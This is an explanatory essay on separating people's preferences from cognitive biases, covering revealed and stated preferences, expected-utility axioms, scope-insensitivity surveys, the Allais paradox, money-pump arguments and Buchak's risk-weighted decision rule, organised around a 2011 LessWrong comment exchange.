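# Separating preferences from cognitive biases with a utility function

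## What are a preference, a bias and a utility function?

People's choices are the main evidence of what they want, but people also choose by mistake, out of habit, or without noticing that they had a choice. Separating preferences from cognitive biases means deciding how much of a given behaviour expresses what the person wants and how much comes from error. Economists face this problem when they judge whether a policy leaves people better off, and philosophers face it when they ask which moral intuitions to trust. People who hope to build an AI that acts on human values face it too.

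An employee joins a firm that enrols all new staff in its pension plan unless they opt out. She never fills in a form, and a year later she is still in the plan, paying in at the rate the firm chose. Does she want this pension, or is she making an error by keeping it?

We can infer little from her behaviour alone, because so many people keep whatever arrangement they start with. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) reports figures from four American companies that changed the default for their retirement plans. When new staff had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were. If the people hired before and after the change were much alike, at least half of them ended up wherever the default put them.

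The employee may have kept the default contribution rate for any of several reasons. She may have read the terms and liked them. She may believe, perhaps wrongly, that her employer chose the default as a careful recommendation. Or she may know that another rate would suit her better but keep putting off the change. Her contributions would be the same in each case, but whether they reflect a preference or a mistake depends on the reason.

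### Three senses of "preference"

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. *Preferences* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this ranking as subjective, so "Ann prefers tea to coffee" is a claim about Ann, not about whether tea is better. Writers differ over where to look for the ranking, and three usages of the word matter here.

Revealed preference is the ranking that an observer infers from a person's choices. On the simplest rule, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if she picked X when Y was also available. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference entirely through choice, which would have freed economics from talk about mental states. By this definition, the employee prefers being in the plan, while a colleague who joined under the old sign-up rule and did just as little prefers being out of it. Lecture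 slides by the economist Laibson (2010) report how participation in a retirement plan varied with the enrolment rule. After a year in the job, about 50% of staff took part when the firm cut enrolment down to ticking a box, 70% when it required everyone to make a choice, and 90% when it enrolled them by default. All three figures record what people did, and Laibson asks which of them is the "normative preference", the economists' term for a preference that represents a person's actual interests.

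A stated preference is the ranking a person gives when asked. It can differ from the revealed preference. Beshears and colleagues describe a survey at one firm in which two-thirds of respondents said they were saving too little. A third of those undersavers planned to raise their contributions within two months, and almost none did. Economists have traditionally distrusted such reports because a statement usually has no consequences for the person making it. Beshears and colleagues reply that researchers can measure statements, model them and use them to predict later behaviour. People can also state preferences between outcomes that nobody gets to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of preferring to win one lottery prize rather than another.

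An idealised preference is what a person would prefer after fuller information and careful reflection. The philosopher Richard Arneson's version, quoted in the encyclopedia, requires thorough deliberation in a calm mood, with all the pertinent facts and no errors of reasoning. For the employee, this might be the rate she would settle on after a long afternoon with a good pension adviser. Nobody can observe an idealised preference directly, and according to the encyclopedia, there seems to be no easy way to work it out from a person's present preferences and circumstances. Applying Arneson's definition also requires a prior view of what counts as a reasoning error.

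The three kinds of preference can differ within one person. The employee may reveal a preference for the default rate, state a preference for saving more, and yet prefer, if she reflected, to save less and pay off a loan. Saying that she is "acting against her preferences" means little unless the speaker specifies which kind.

### Utility functions and what their numbers mean

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, so that outcomes a person prefers get higher numbers and outcomes she is indifferent between get equal numbers. This is possible only if her preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility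 function over the three, because no three numbers can make A's higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's.

As long as the outcomes are certain, the numbers carry only an order. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same preferences as 1, 2 and 3,000. Gambles give the gaps between the numbers a meaning. The LessWrong article *utility function* uses ice cream to show how. Suppose a person's utility is 0 for no ice cream, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For three options this gives:

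- Option A, an even chance of chocolate or nothing: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4
- Option B, vanilla for certain: 1 × 5 = 5
- Option C, a 70% chance of chocolate and a 30% chance of nothing: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.6

A person who follows expected utility therefore ranks C above B and B above A. She is indifferent between vanilla and a gamble on chocolate when the chance of chocolate is 5/8, or 62.5%. The utility numbers get their meaning from running this calculation backwards. The chance of chocolate at which she is indifferent determines where vanilla sits on the scale from nothing to chocolate. Frank Ramsey pioneered this approach in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined it in 1944.

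The scale has no natural zero or unit, much like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling every utility and adding ten gives the ice creams 10, 20 and 26, and the three options 18, 20 and 21.2, in the same order as before. Calling chocolate "1.6 times as good" as vanilla is therefore meaningless, because on the new scale the ratio is 1.3. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 25 and 64, which still rank the flavours correctly, but option A is now worth 32 and option B only 25, so the squared numbers describe somebody with a different attitude to gambles. The numbers also don't measure pleasure. Nineteenth-century economists used "utility" for a quantity of pleasure, but in the modern theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, the preferences come first and the numbers only represent them.

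Expected utility is used in two ways, and much of the dispute depends on which one a writer means. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats it as a theory of how people should decide, while classical economics often used it to describe how they do decide. Suppose the ice-cream eater picks option A over option B. Someone using the theory to describe her choices concludes that 0, 5 and 8 were the wrong numbers for her and looks for better ones, but someone using it as a standard, and confident of the numbers, concludes that she made a mistake.

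### Cognitive biases and their standards

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from some stated standard. Systematic errors lean in one direction, as when a clerk always rounds in the firm's favour, rather than varying at random. People who use the word "bias" seldom name the standard. Phil Goetz, a frequent writer on the forum LessWrong, made it explicit in *Only humans can have human values* (2010), which defines a bias as a reasoning procedure whose outcome "does not agree with some logic". Goetz imagines interviewing a man called Fred about his preferences, writing down a utility function from the answers, and then watching Fred depart from it in a consistent direction. Fred is biased relative to that function, but the interview may have missed something he wants, in which case the function is wrong.

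A belief is an error if it conflicts with the evidence or the rules of probability. In surveys that Beshears and colleagues cite, workers on average rated an investment in their own employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. An observer can show that this is false without knowing what the workers want from their savings. A worker who puts all her retirement money into her employer's shares may be cautious but misinformed about which option is safer.

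Errors of choice are harder to identify. The person has the facts right but still picks the wrong thing by some standard, which has to come from her aims or from a rule about how choices should fit together. Beshears and colleagues report that 70% of American smokers wanted to quit, and that 41% had tried in the previous year, stopped for at least a day, and started again. For a smoker who says she wants to quit, the next cigarette is an error if the standard is her stated preference, but not if it is her revealed preference, because smoking it shows that she would rather smoke.

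Consistency can also serve as the standard. In a well-known example, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. A dealer swaps her A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less, and many philosophers take this as proof that her preferences are irrational. But some inconsistencies look innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were an orange beside it. Her choice between an apple and nothing depends on a fruit she does not eat, which breaks a standard rule of consistent choice. The inconsistency disappears if we describe her options as "taking the last piece of fruit" and "taking one piece of several". A verdict of bias therefore depends on both the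 standard and how the observer describes the outcomes.

The employee with the default pension could be making either kind of error. If she mistakes the default for expert advice when it was an administrative convenience, her belief is wrong. If she knows the default suits her badly but keeps postponing the form, her beliefs may be correct, but she isn't following her own plan.

### The exchange of May 2011

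In late April 2011, Luke Muehlhauser posted *What is Metaethics?* on LessWrong. The post introduces metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral language means and whether there are moral facts. Between 2 and 4 May, several mostly pseudonymous users argued in the comments over whether a utility function could separate preferences from biases.

The commenter Eugine_Nier asked how people should sort their own intuitions into preferences and biases. Eugine_Nier had been trying to apply the metaethical essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, to concrete dilemmas, and the distinction seemed very arbitrary. Goetz had pressed the same difficulty a few weeks earlier in *Human errors, human values*. No fact seems to determine whether a given disposition is a preference or a bias, and we can call this the arbitrariness problem.

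Tim Freeman wrote that valid preferences look as though they derive from a utility function over possible future states of the world, and that uncertainty about the future should interact with that function "in the proper way". Freeman classed everything else as bias.

Peterdjones asked what made the utility function itself valid. If it merely restates a person's preferences, the test is circular and confirms whatever the person already prefers. If it removes inconsistencies, or replaces short-term preferences with long-term ones, then it involves something one could fairly call reasoning.

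Freeman declined to call the function valid or invalid. He answered that it was a description of him, and that it "either compresses observations of my behavior better than an alternative description, or it doesn't". Compressing a record means stating it in fewer symbols without losing information. The compression view is the idea that a person's utility function is the one that gives the shortest description of their behaviour. Freeman added that a function about the distant future is no more valid than one about the next hour.

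Peterdjones objected that a description of Freeman would include his biases, whereas the utility function was supposed to pick out only his preferences. Freeman replied that the function was only part of a description, because a full account of his thinking would also need his beliefs, some of which might be false. Peterdjones answered that this still didn't explain the difference between preferences and biases.

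Other replies discussed the word "proper". Wedrifid held that the proper way of handling uncertainty is part of the utility function, and that this way need not be a simple sum of values multiplied by probabilities. Eugine_Nier denied that anyone's uncertainty interacts properly with their preferences, because people suffer from scope insensitivity, in which concern grows far too little as the number of lives or things at stake grows, and from related biases. In Eugine_Nier's view, people's preferences would fit Freeman's rule only after they had tried to extrapolate them into something coherent, and the distinction between a bias and a valid preference became "both important and very arbitrary" during that extrapolation.

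## Why does the line between preferences and biases look arbitrary?

Eugine_Nier supported the word "arbitrary" with two cases that Phil Goetz had compared in *Human errors, human values*. People want to punish criminals, even if there is a painless and cheaper way to prevent crime. This desire may have evolved because punishment reduced crime. Most of Goetz's readers agreed that it is an error of judgement, since we can work out its purpose and serve that purpose better by reasoning. Most people also want sex, a desire that evolved because it led to children. We can also work out that purpose and serve it more efficiently than by "going out to bars every evening for ten years", yet few people would call the desire for sex an error and try to get rid of it.

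If a single standard separated preferences from biases, we should be able to say what it is. Goetz had argued a year earlier that no such standard exists.

### Goetz's argument

The argument in *Only humans can have human values* turns on dispositions that have outlived the purpose for which they evolved. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Many human likes and dislikes evolved because they served a purpose. Liking sex led to children, and liking fat, sugar and salt led our ancestors to good nutrition.
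2. In a new environment the like and the purpose can come apart. An observer who wants to know the person's true preference then has to choose between them.
3. Suppose the observer chooses the purpose. Then couples who use birth control are making a mistake, which most people deny.
4. Suppose the observer chooses the like itself. Then a taste for sugar is a true human value, and so is the pleasure that, according to Goetz, men naturally take in hitting strangers with sticks. In a world full of friendly mechanical snakes, our fear of them would be a value to preserve. Most people reject at least some of these verdicts.
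5. So people follow neither rule consistently. They switch between the two, and the dominant values of their culture decide when. A modern reader condemns the enjoyment of violence, but Homer, Goetz says, would not have agreed.
6. Anyone who relies on these intuitions to separate values from biases has therefore assumed a set of values at the start, and the reasoning is circular.

Goetz concludes that abstracting "human values" from human behaviour is an ill-posed problem, one whose data do not determine an answer. But Goetz thinks we can identify the parts of our values that are evolutionarily stable, and that people argue mostly about how to extend them to situations our ancestors never met. In the 2011 post, Goetz adds that there is no point in trying to design AIs that encode human values until somebody has a general procedure for telling values from errors. Goetz suspected that people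 could develop such a procedure only after agreeing that utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total good they do, is the only valid ethics, and agreeing on how to add up the good of different people.

Step 4 is the weakest. A commenter called wuwei replied that a liking for sugary food can be a true preference without committing anyone to a bad diet, because people also want to be healthy and may want that more. We could treat violence the same way, since a man may really enjoy it but care more about not hurting anyone. Goetz answered that we do settle these cases by weighing each liking, but against a whole network of other values that has more than one stable arrangement. That seems a fair reply, but it shifts the dispute from whether the likings are real, which both sides can now accept, to how much each should weigh. A bias can then reappear as too much or too little weight.

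The comparison of punishment with sex also obscures the difference between means and ends. Someone who wants criminals punished only to reduce crime is making a mistake by her own standards if she turns down a cheaper method, but someone who wants punishment for its own sake is not. Goetz's earlier post *Crime and punishment* argues that most people do want it for its own sake, because they would be upset if prisoners could go in on a Friday and come out reformed on Sunday. If so, the readers who called the wish to punish an error were treating as a means something that most people want as an end. One commenter on that post added that deterrence works only if society guarantees the punishment in advance, so people who insist on punishing after the harm is done, with no thought of deterrence, may be serving the evolved purpose quite well.

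### Paying for 2,000 birds or 200,000

Eugine_Nier's main example of a bias was scope insensitivity, and a well-known demonstration of it came from research prompted by the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Economists expected the authorities to price the damage by contingent valuation, which asks people in a survey how much they would pay for something that no market sells. Exxon hired a research team to investigate whether the method works, and *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reported the team's findings.

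In May and June 1991, recruiters approached adults in two shopping malls in Georgia. The shoppers read that migrating waterfowl die when they land in uncovered ponds of waste oil, and that a proposed regulation would make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets. They then wrote down how much they would pay for this protection. The questionnaire had three versions, which differed only in the number of birds that the nets would save each year. 398 people read 2,000, 408 read 20,000 and 399 read 200,000.

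If every bird had been worth the same to these people, those who read about 200,000 birds would have offered a hundred times as much as those who read about 2,000. The researchers looked only for some increase, and found none. Desvousges, who had expected the survey to pass this test, later wrote that the three groups gave essentially the same answer. The team had excluded 29% of the responses, mostly from people who objected to the question or named no sum, but other ways of cleaning the data gave the same result.

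In a companion survey about oil spills, people who named their own figure offered more for a programme against small spills than for one against all spills, including small ones. Only 3% of them offered $1,000 or more, but when the questionnaire proposed $1,000 and asked for a yes or no, 34% said yes.

One reading of the bird study is that people fail to multiply. They picture a bird soaked in oil and base the payment on how the picture makes them feel, so the number of birds hardly affects it. The shoppers care about birds, and by that standard their answers are biased.

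Kahneman and Knetsch (1992) offered another reading of such answers in *Valuing public goods*. They claimed that the answers reflect "the willingness to pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing to public goods" (quoted in Carson, 1997, *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*). Public goods are goods, such as clean air, that people enjoy whether or not they have paid. A person buying the satisfaction of having helped may get as much of it from saving 2,000 birds as from saving 200,000. If so, she can offer the same amount for both without making a mistake.

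Later studies fit this reading but don't establish it. In *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman and Ritov (1994) asked some people how much they would contribute to measures against various threats to health and the environment, and asked others to rate the personal satisfaction of contributing. According to Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, the sums people state correlate highly with other measures of how much a cause attracts them. We would expect the same correlation if people simply cared about birds, since people are usually glad to help causes they value. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the sums express attitudes, as applause does, rather than economic preferences. That would explain how so many people could accept $1,000 when so few would name that sum themselves.

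To decide between multiplication and moral satisfaction, we would need to know what the satisfaction is about. Suppose a shopper has offered $50 to save 2,000 birds, and we tell her that the same $50 could save 200,000 at another set of ponds. If she moves her money at once, the number mattered to her all along, and she neglected it in her first answer. If she doesn't care about the difference, she may have been buying a good feeling. Some economists think a buyer's motives don't matter, so long as she would really pay. Carson cites Harrison's reply to Kahneman and Knetsch, in which Harrison writes "I call my utility 'jolly'" and says that what other people call theirs is their own business.

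Carson, who practises contingent valuation, blames poor surveys for many of the results in which people offer about the same amount for more of a good. Respondents may take a vaguely described good as a symbol of something larger, or doubt that anyone will deliver it. If they are asked to pay for a habitat to protect two of the five endangered species living there, they may reason that the purchase will save all five and offer what they would for five. Carson counts more than 30 tests that used separate samples for different quantities, and argues that careful design can generally avoid the problem. He also checked Kahneman's often-repeated finding that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small part of the province, and found that the difference on Kahneman's own graph was about 50%.

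One weakness of the bird study is that each shopper saw only one number and had nothing to compare it with. In a 2010 foreword, Kevin Boyle, one of Desvousges and colleagues, pointed out that buyers in a market can see the alternatives next to each other. Critics of the method have not changed their minds either, and the OECD notes that the economist Jerry Hausman called it "hopeless" in 2012. If the shoppers doubted that the nets would save the stated number of birds, or had no idea whether 20,000 is a lot, then we can learn little from their answers about either their values or their arithmetic.

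Thought experiments avoid these practical problems, but people disagree about them in the same way. Yudkowsky argued that one person being tortured for fifty years would be better than an unimaginably large number of people each getting a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. Most people choose the specks. Some of them say human values round tiny harms down to zero, while Yudkowsky says they are reasoning badly. One commenter on *Human errors, human values* admitted to rejecting the torture first and then adjusting a utility function until it gave the same answer, which "felt an awful lot like rationalizing".

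### Four tests on three cases

One possible general test is evolved purpose, under which a disposition becomes an error once we can serve its purpose better in some other way. Goetz's readers seem to have applied this test to the wish to punish, but it would also make sex with contraception an error. Some people accept that conclusion. Goetz mentions Catholics, who let the underlying purpose override what people enjoy because they take it to express God's will, but natural selection has no comparable authority. The test is also hard to apply to people who would pay about the same amount however many birds are saved. Somebody would first have to explain what indifference to large numbers evolved for, and most explanations would be guesswork.

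A commenter on the 2011 post proposed that if two situations are alike in the ways that matter but our intuitions about them differ, one of the intuitions is an error. For example, in the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one, and our answer shouldn't change if the trolley becomes a subway car. To apply this test, we first have to decide which differences matter. Utilitarians treat pushing a man onto the track as equivalent to flipping a switch that sends the trolley towards him, but people who would flip the switch and not push think the difference is important. The commenter accepted that someone has to choose which analogies take priority over which intuitions.

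Consistency is also too weak a test for separating preferences from biases. A man can consistently want every criminal to suffer, whatever it takes and even if nobody benefits. A donor can consistently be willing to pay exactly $50 to prevent any number of deaths, whether of birds or people, but most of us would think that donor has something to correct.

We might look instead at how much a disposition interferes with the person's other goals. This test works for the birds, at least for a donor who wants to save as many as possible, because paying the same for fewer birds wastes her money. It also counts against expensive prisons if cheaper methods would leave her safer. But every goal takes time and money from the others. The man who spends ten years of evenings in bars may miss a promotion, but working for the promotion would have taken up those evenings. If serious harm to other goals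 were enough to make something an error, a mother who gives up her career to care for a sick child would be biased. To avoid that conclusion, we have to decide how much each goal counts, which is the question that wuwei and Goetz were left with.

If strong feelings are the test of a real preference, we get the answer most people want about sex. But by the same test, the wish to punish is a preference, at least in people who are outraged enough, and so is a terror of harmless snakes. The test also fails to identify scope insensitivity as a bias. A person may feel strongly about one oil-soaked bird and feel almost nothing extra for the next 198,000. If feelings measure value, those birds have almost no value to her, and she is right to pay nothing for them. The test could never show that anyone is scope insensitive, because having weak feelings about large numbers is a large part of scope insensitivity.

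### Weakness of will

Freeman's own example of something that should not count as a preference was weakness of will, which philosophers also call akrasia. A person is weak-willed when she judges one option to be best, is able to take it, and deliberately takes another.

Many choices look weak-willed from outside but are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) gives the example of Jimmy, who chooses one dessert while judging another to be healthier. His choice is not odd if the healthier option is dry cereal and the other is a rich chocolate dessert, because health is only one of the things he cares about. He would be weak-willed if he concluded that, all things considered, he ought to have the cereal, and then ate the chocolate anyway. An observer who saw only what Jimmy ate could not tell whether he was weak-willed.

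Freeman was drafting a specification for an AI that would infer everyone's preferences and pursue a weighted average of them. If the AI took Freeman's weakness of will, or akrasia, for one of those preferences, it would help Freeman procrastinate. Freeman therefore wanted to classify akrasia as a failure to act with a purpose, but was also drawn to the opposite view. If akrasia has no cure, it is hard to say in what sense a weak-willed person wants to do the worthwhile thing. She may just be talking about plans that sound nice but that she doesn't really want to carry out. Freeman tentatively suggested that the important preference might be the wish for a cure, though this leaves open whether a person's wish to behave differently should count for more than her actual behaviour.

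Another participant suggested that people simply have several utility functions. On this view the conflict is symmetrical, because removing procrastination would serve a person's resolve just as much as removing guilt would serve the urge to procrastinate. Many people who struggle with their own will would disagree, since they side with one over the other. Testing whether an urge interferes with a person's other goals works better here than it did for the man in the bars, because a weak-willed person has already said which of her goals matters more. Testing by strength of feeling works less well, since the craving is often the stronger feeling at the moment of temptation.

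### Vague, dependent on purpose, or not there at all

A natural reply to Goetz is that preferences and biases can have clear cases even if the line between them is blurred. Nobody can name the minute at which day turns into night, but noon is clearly day. Similarly, liking chocolate more than vanilla is a preference, and wrongly believing that your employer's shares are safer than a diversified fund is an error. Goetz grants some of this. *Only humans can have human values* says that we can call a heuristic a bias if it leans in one direction across a wide range of domains, and that most of the biases in the literature appear to be of this kind.

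People who call the line arbitrary can mean at least three things, and the reply works against only some of them.

People who call the line arbitrary may mean that it is vague, so that some cases in the middle have no answer. Goetz tells an "allegedly true" story about a psychology class that leaned forward and looked interested whenever their professor walked to the left side of the room, and looked bored when he walked to the right. By the end of the semester he was giving the entire lecture from the front left corner, and he was surprised when they asked him why. Did he have a bias towards the left, or a preference for attentive students? What if he kept standing there the next semester, in front of a new class? Goetz thinks there is no right answer. We could agree and still be sure about the chocolate and the shares. The failure of the four tests is also compatible with vagueness, since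 doctors have no single test for illness either and can usually tell who is ill.

A different claim is that the line depends on our purposes. Suppose people in a survey say they would pay the same amount to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. A charity that wants to predict donations can treat that amount as what its donors want to give. A court can't use it to decide how much an oil company owes for dead birds, because the damages would be the same however many birds died. The charity and the court may still agree on every fact about the people who answered. This claim implies that calling something a bias is incomplete until we say what the label is for. It doesn't imply that the line is vague, since the line may be quite sharp once we know the purpose.

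The most radical claim is that no fact determines where the line between preferences and biases falls, even after we have named a purpose and learned everything about the person. Goetz comes close to making this claim. Goetz argues that more observations won't help, because we need to know whether someone's true value would agree with her present behaviour if we changed her reasoning or her surroundings, and her present behaviour never contains that information. A later mathematical result makes a related point about behaviour in general. Looking inside the head wouldn't help either. If a moth steers by keeping a constant angle to the moon, its brain has no separate compartments for a belief about the moon, a preference about it and a habit of flying. Goetz thinks human brains don't keep these separate either.

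The point about brains isn't enough to support Goetz's conclusion. A shop can have a policy of undercutting its rival even if no document records the policy and it is spread across price lists, staff habits and a manager's hunches. Tuesday's high price for milk can still be a slip, depending on how the shop would respond if someone pointed it out. Goetz could answer that people, unlike shops, often respond in several conflicting ways, depending on who points out the slip and how.

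## Do the rules for choice under uncertainty draw the line?

Freeman's first answer to Eugine_Nier was that valid preferences come from a utility function over possible futures, which uncertainty should affect "in the proper way". Freeman didn't say what the proper way is, but the standard candidate is to prefer the option with the highest expected utility. If Freeman meant this, we can test for bias without having any opinion about birds, prisons or sex, by checking whether any assignment of utilities would lead a person to choose among gambles as she does. If none would, she has made a mistake.

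This test has an advantage over looking for evolved purposes or strong feelings, because mathematicians have worked out exactly which preferences pass it.

### Four axioms and a theorem

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern set out conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences among gambles. A gamble here is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a gamble with a probability of 1. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has four axioms. Completeness and transitivity, which a utility function over certain outcomes already needed, now apply to gambles as well. The other two are new:

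- Continuity: if she ranks three gambles from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one.
- Independence: if she ranks one gamble at least as high as another, she keeps that ranking when we mix both with the same third gamble in the same proportions. The reverse also holds, so a part that two gambles share should not affect which of them she prefers.

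The continuity axiom is harder to accept than it first appears. Suppose a woman prefers two dollars to one dollar, and one dollar to death. Continuity implies that she would trade a sure dollar for a gamble that pays two dollars but carries some tiny chance of death. Many people say they would never do this, though they accept a small risk of death when they cross a busy road to buy a cheaper coffee. A believer who gives eternal life infinite value, as in Pascal's wager, violates the axiom, but it would be odd to call the belief a bias for that reason alone.

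The theorem is that if a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, she has a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble as she does. Her preferences determine this function except for its zero and unit. Conversely, anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility satisfies the axioms.

The ice-cream eater from the first section shows why. She likes chocolate best and no ice cream least, so continuity guarantees that some chance of chocolate, in her case 62.5%, is as good to her as a vanilla cone. If she is offered a 40% chance of vanilla and otherwise nothing, independence lets us replace the vanilla with a 62.5% chance of chocolate without making the gamble better or worse. She then has a 25% chance of chocolate overall (40% of 62.5%). This assumes that she cares only about the overall chances and not about how many stages the gamble has. We can reduce every gamble on ice cream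 to a single chance of chocolate in the same way, and she will prefer the gamble with the highest chance. That chance is the gamble's expected utility, on a scale where no ice cream is 0 and chocolate is 1.

None of this proves that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms, but it does change what a defender of expected utility has to argue, as the philosopher Lara Buchak points out in *Risk and Tradeoffs*. A woman who will face a choice only once may ask why she should care about the average result. The defender now only has to persuade her that each axiom is a reasonable condition on her preferences, not that averages matter.

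Even if she accepts all four axioms, they only require her preferences to be consistent with each other, so they rule out less than Freeman's critics might expect. A donor who gets the same utility from saving 2,000 birds as from saving 200,000 can satisfy all four. Scope insensitivity, Eugine_Nier's main example of a bias, therefore need not violate any of them.

### The Allais case

Most of the difficulty comes from the independence rule. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people break it. We can picture the choices as bets on a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

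| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Mixed gamble | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% gamble | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 10% gamble | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

A person chooses between the sure million and the mixed gamble, then separately between the 11% gamble and the 10% gamble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people prefer the sure million in the first choice and the 10% gamble in the second.

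Their reasons are easy to understand. Buchak imagines a man who takes the guaranteed million in the first choice because the chance of an extra four million isn't enough to make him risk getting nothing. In the second choice, he may well get nothing whichever option he picks, and his chances of winning are nearly the same either way, so he goes for the larger prize.

No utility function is consistent with both answers. We can set u(0) = 0 and u($1 million) = 1 because a utility function's zero and unit are arbitrary. That leaves only u($5 million) unknown.

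- The sure million has an expected utility of 1, and the mixed gamble has 0.89 + 0.1 × u($5 million). To prefer the sure million, he needs u($5 million) to be below 1.1.
- The 10% gamble has 0.1 × u($5 million), and the 11% gamble has 0.11. To prefer the 10% gamble, he needs u($5 million) to be above 1.1.

Either choice is fine on its own. Someone who values $5 million at 1.05 would take the sure million, and someone who values it at 1.5 would take the 10% gamble. So if there is an error, it is in making both choices, and we can't tell from the theorem which one a person who makes both should take back.

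In each choice in the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option he picks. They pay a million in the first choice and nothing in the second. If we cover up that column, the two choices become identical. He can have a million on all eleven remaining tickets, or five million on ten of them and nothing on the other. Under the independence axiom, the covered column shouldn't affect which option people prefer, but for most people it does.

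### Leading someone into a sure loss

One argument for ignoring the covered column is that the winning ticket either is or isn't among tickets 12 to 100. If it is, his choice makes no difference to what he gets. If it isn't, he faces the same eleven tickets in both cases. So the covered column seems to give him no reason to choose differently.

Many people find this argument convincing, but it depends on judging the tickets one group at a time, and the man with the Allais preferences cares about the gamble as a whole. He likes the sure million because *every* ticket pays, and splitting the tickets into groups leaves that reason out from the start.

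According to a second argument, this costs him money. Suppose a woman with the Allais preferences owns the 11% gamble. She prefers the 10% gamble, so she pays a dealer a dollar to swap. An official then announces whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven.

If it isn't, she gets nothing, as she would have with her original gamble, and she is a dollar poorer. If it is, she now has ten chances in eleven of winning $5 million. The dealer then offers her a guaranteed $1 million instead, for one more dollar. If she likes certainty enough to accept, she ends up with a million minus two dollars, when her original gamble would have paid the full million. Whichever ticket wins, she is a dollar or two worse off than if she had never traded.

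She might refuse the second offer because she prefers ten chances in eleven of $5 million to a certain million. In that case the dealer can start from the other pair of options. He gives her the sure million in exchange for the mixed gamble and a dollar. If the winning ticket is among the first eleven, he sells her back the ten chances in eleven for another dollar. Again she has what she started with, less a dollar or two.

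So the dealer can profit however she ranks the two prizes after the announcement, as long as she always trades according to her preference at that moment. The main objections are to that assumption.

One reply is that she can look ahead. If she knows she will take the certain million when the dealer comes back, the 10% gamble is no use to her, because she will give it up in the only case where it could pay. So she refuses the first trade and keeps her dollar. This avoids the loss, but she would now pay the official to say nothing until the end, even though the information is free and concerns her own money. Without it, she could buy the 10% gamble and would not want to swap it back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this readiness to refuse free information as a separate objection to theories that give up independence.

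The philosopher Edward McClennen developed another reply, called resolute choice, in which she makes a plan and sticks to it. She bought the 10% gamble knowing that the draw might reach the last eleven tickets, so when it does, she declines the certain million. The dealer gets only his first dollar, in exchange for the gamble she wanted. But her choice between a certain million and ten chances in eleven then depends on how she came to face it. If someone had offered her the same two options without the earlier gamble, she might have taken the million.

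According to the encyclopedia's summary, Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that people who don't maximise expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or care about something other than the consequences still ahead of them.

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina gave an example in which it doesn't seem to be a mistake to care about risks that are already over. A mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. This breaks independence, because someone who is indifferent between two outcomes should also be indifferent between either outcome and a coin toss between them. The daughter wins the toss. The son points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to his sister, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, telling him that he has had his chance.

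Most of us would side with the mother. Her preference depends on a coin toss that is over, but the fairness of the toss is a good reason for this. The woman with the lottery tickets needs a reason too, and "I would have hated to give up a certain million" may or may not be good enough. The sure-loss argument gives her a motive to look for a good reason, but it doesn't prove that she can't find one.

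### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

Allais thought the reason was a good one. He held that people care about the spread of possible results as well as their average, and that they are entitled to. Buchak sets out a more recent version of this idea at length in *Risk and Rationality* (2013).

Buchak begins with how expected utility explains caution. Suppose someone would rather have $50 than toss a fair coin for $100 or nothing. If she maximises expected utility, the first $50 must be worth more to her than the second. This is true of Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would still rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. If we insist that Bob maximises expected utility, we have to conclude, contrary to what he would tell us, that the second $50 means less to him.

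The alternative is to add a third ingredient besides utilities and probabilities. We can value a gamble with two outcomes by starting with the worse one and adding something for the chance of doing better:

value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

Here p is the probability of the better outcome. The risk function r turns p into a weight between 0 and 1 and, like the utility function, is specific to the person. Buchak requires only that r(0) = 0, that r(1) = 1, and that r never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula is expected utility. If r(p) = p², the better outcome of a fair coin toss gets a weight of a quarter instead of a half. If Bob has this risk function and values every dollar equally, a toss for $100 or nothing is worth $25 to him, so he takes the $50.

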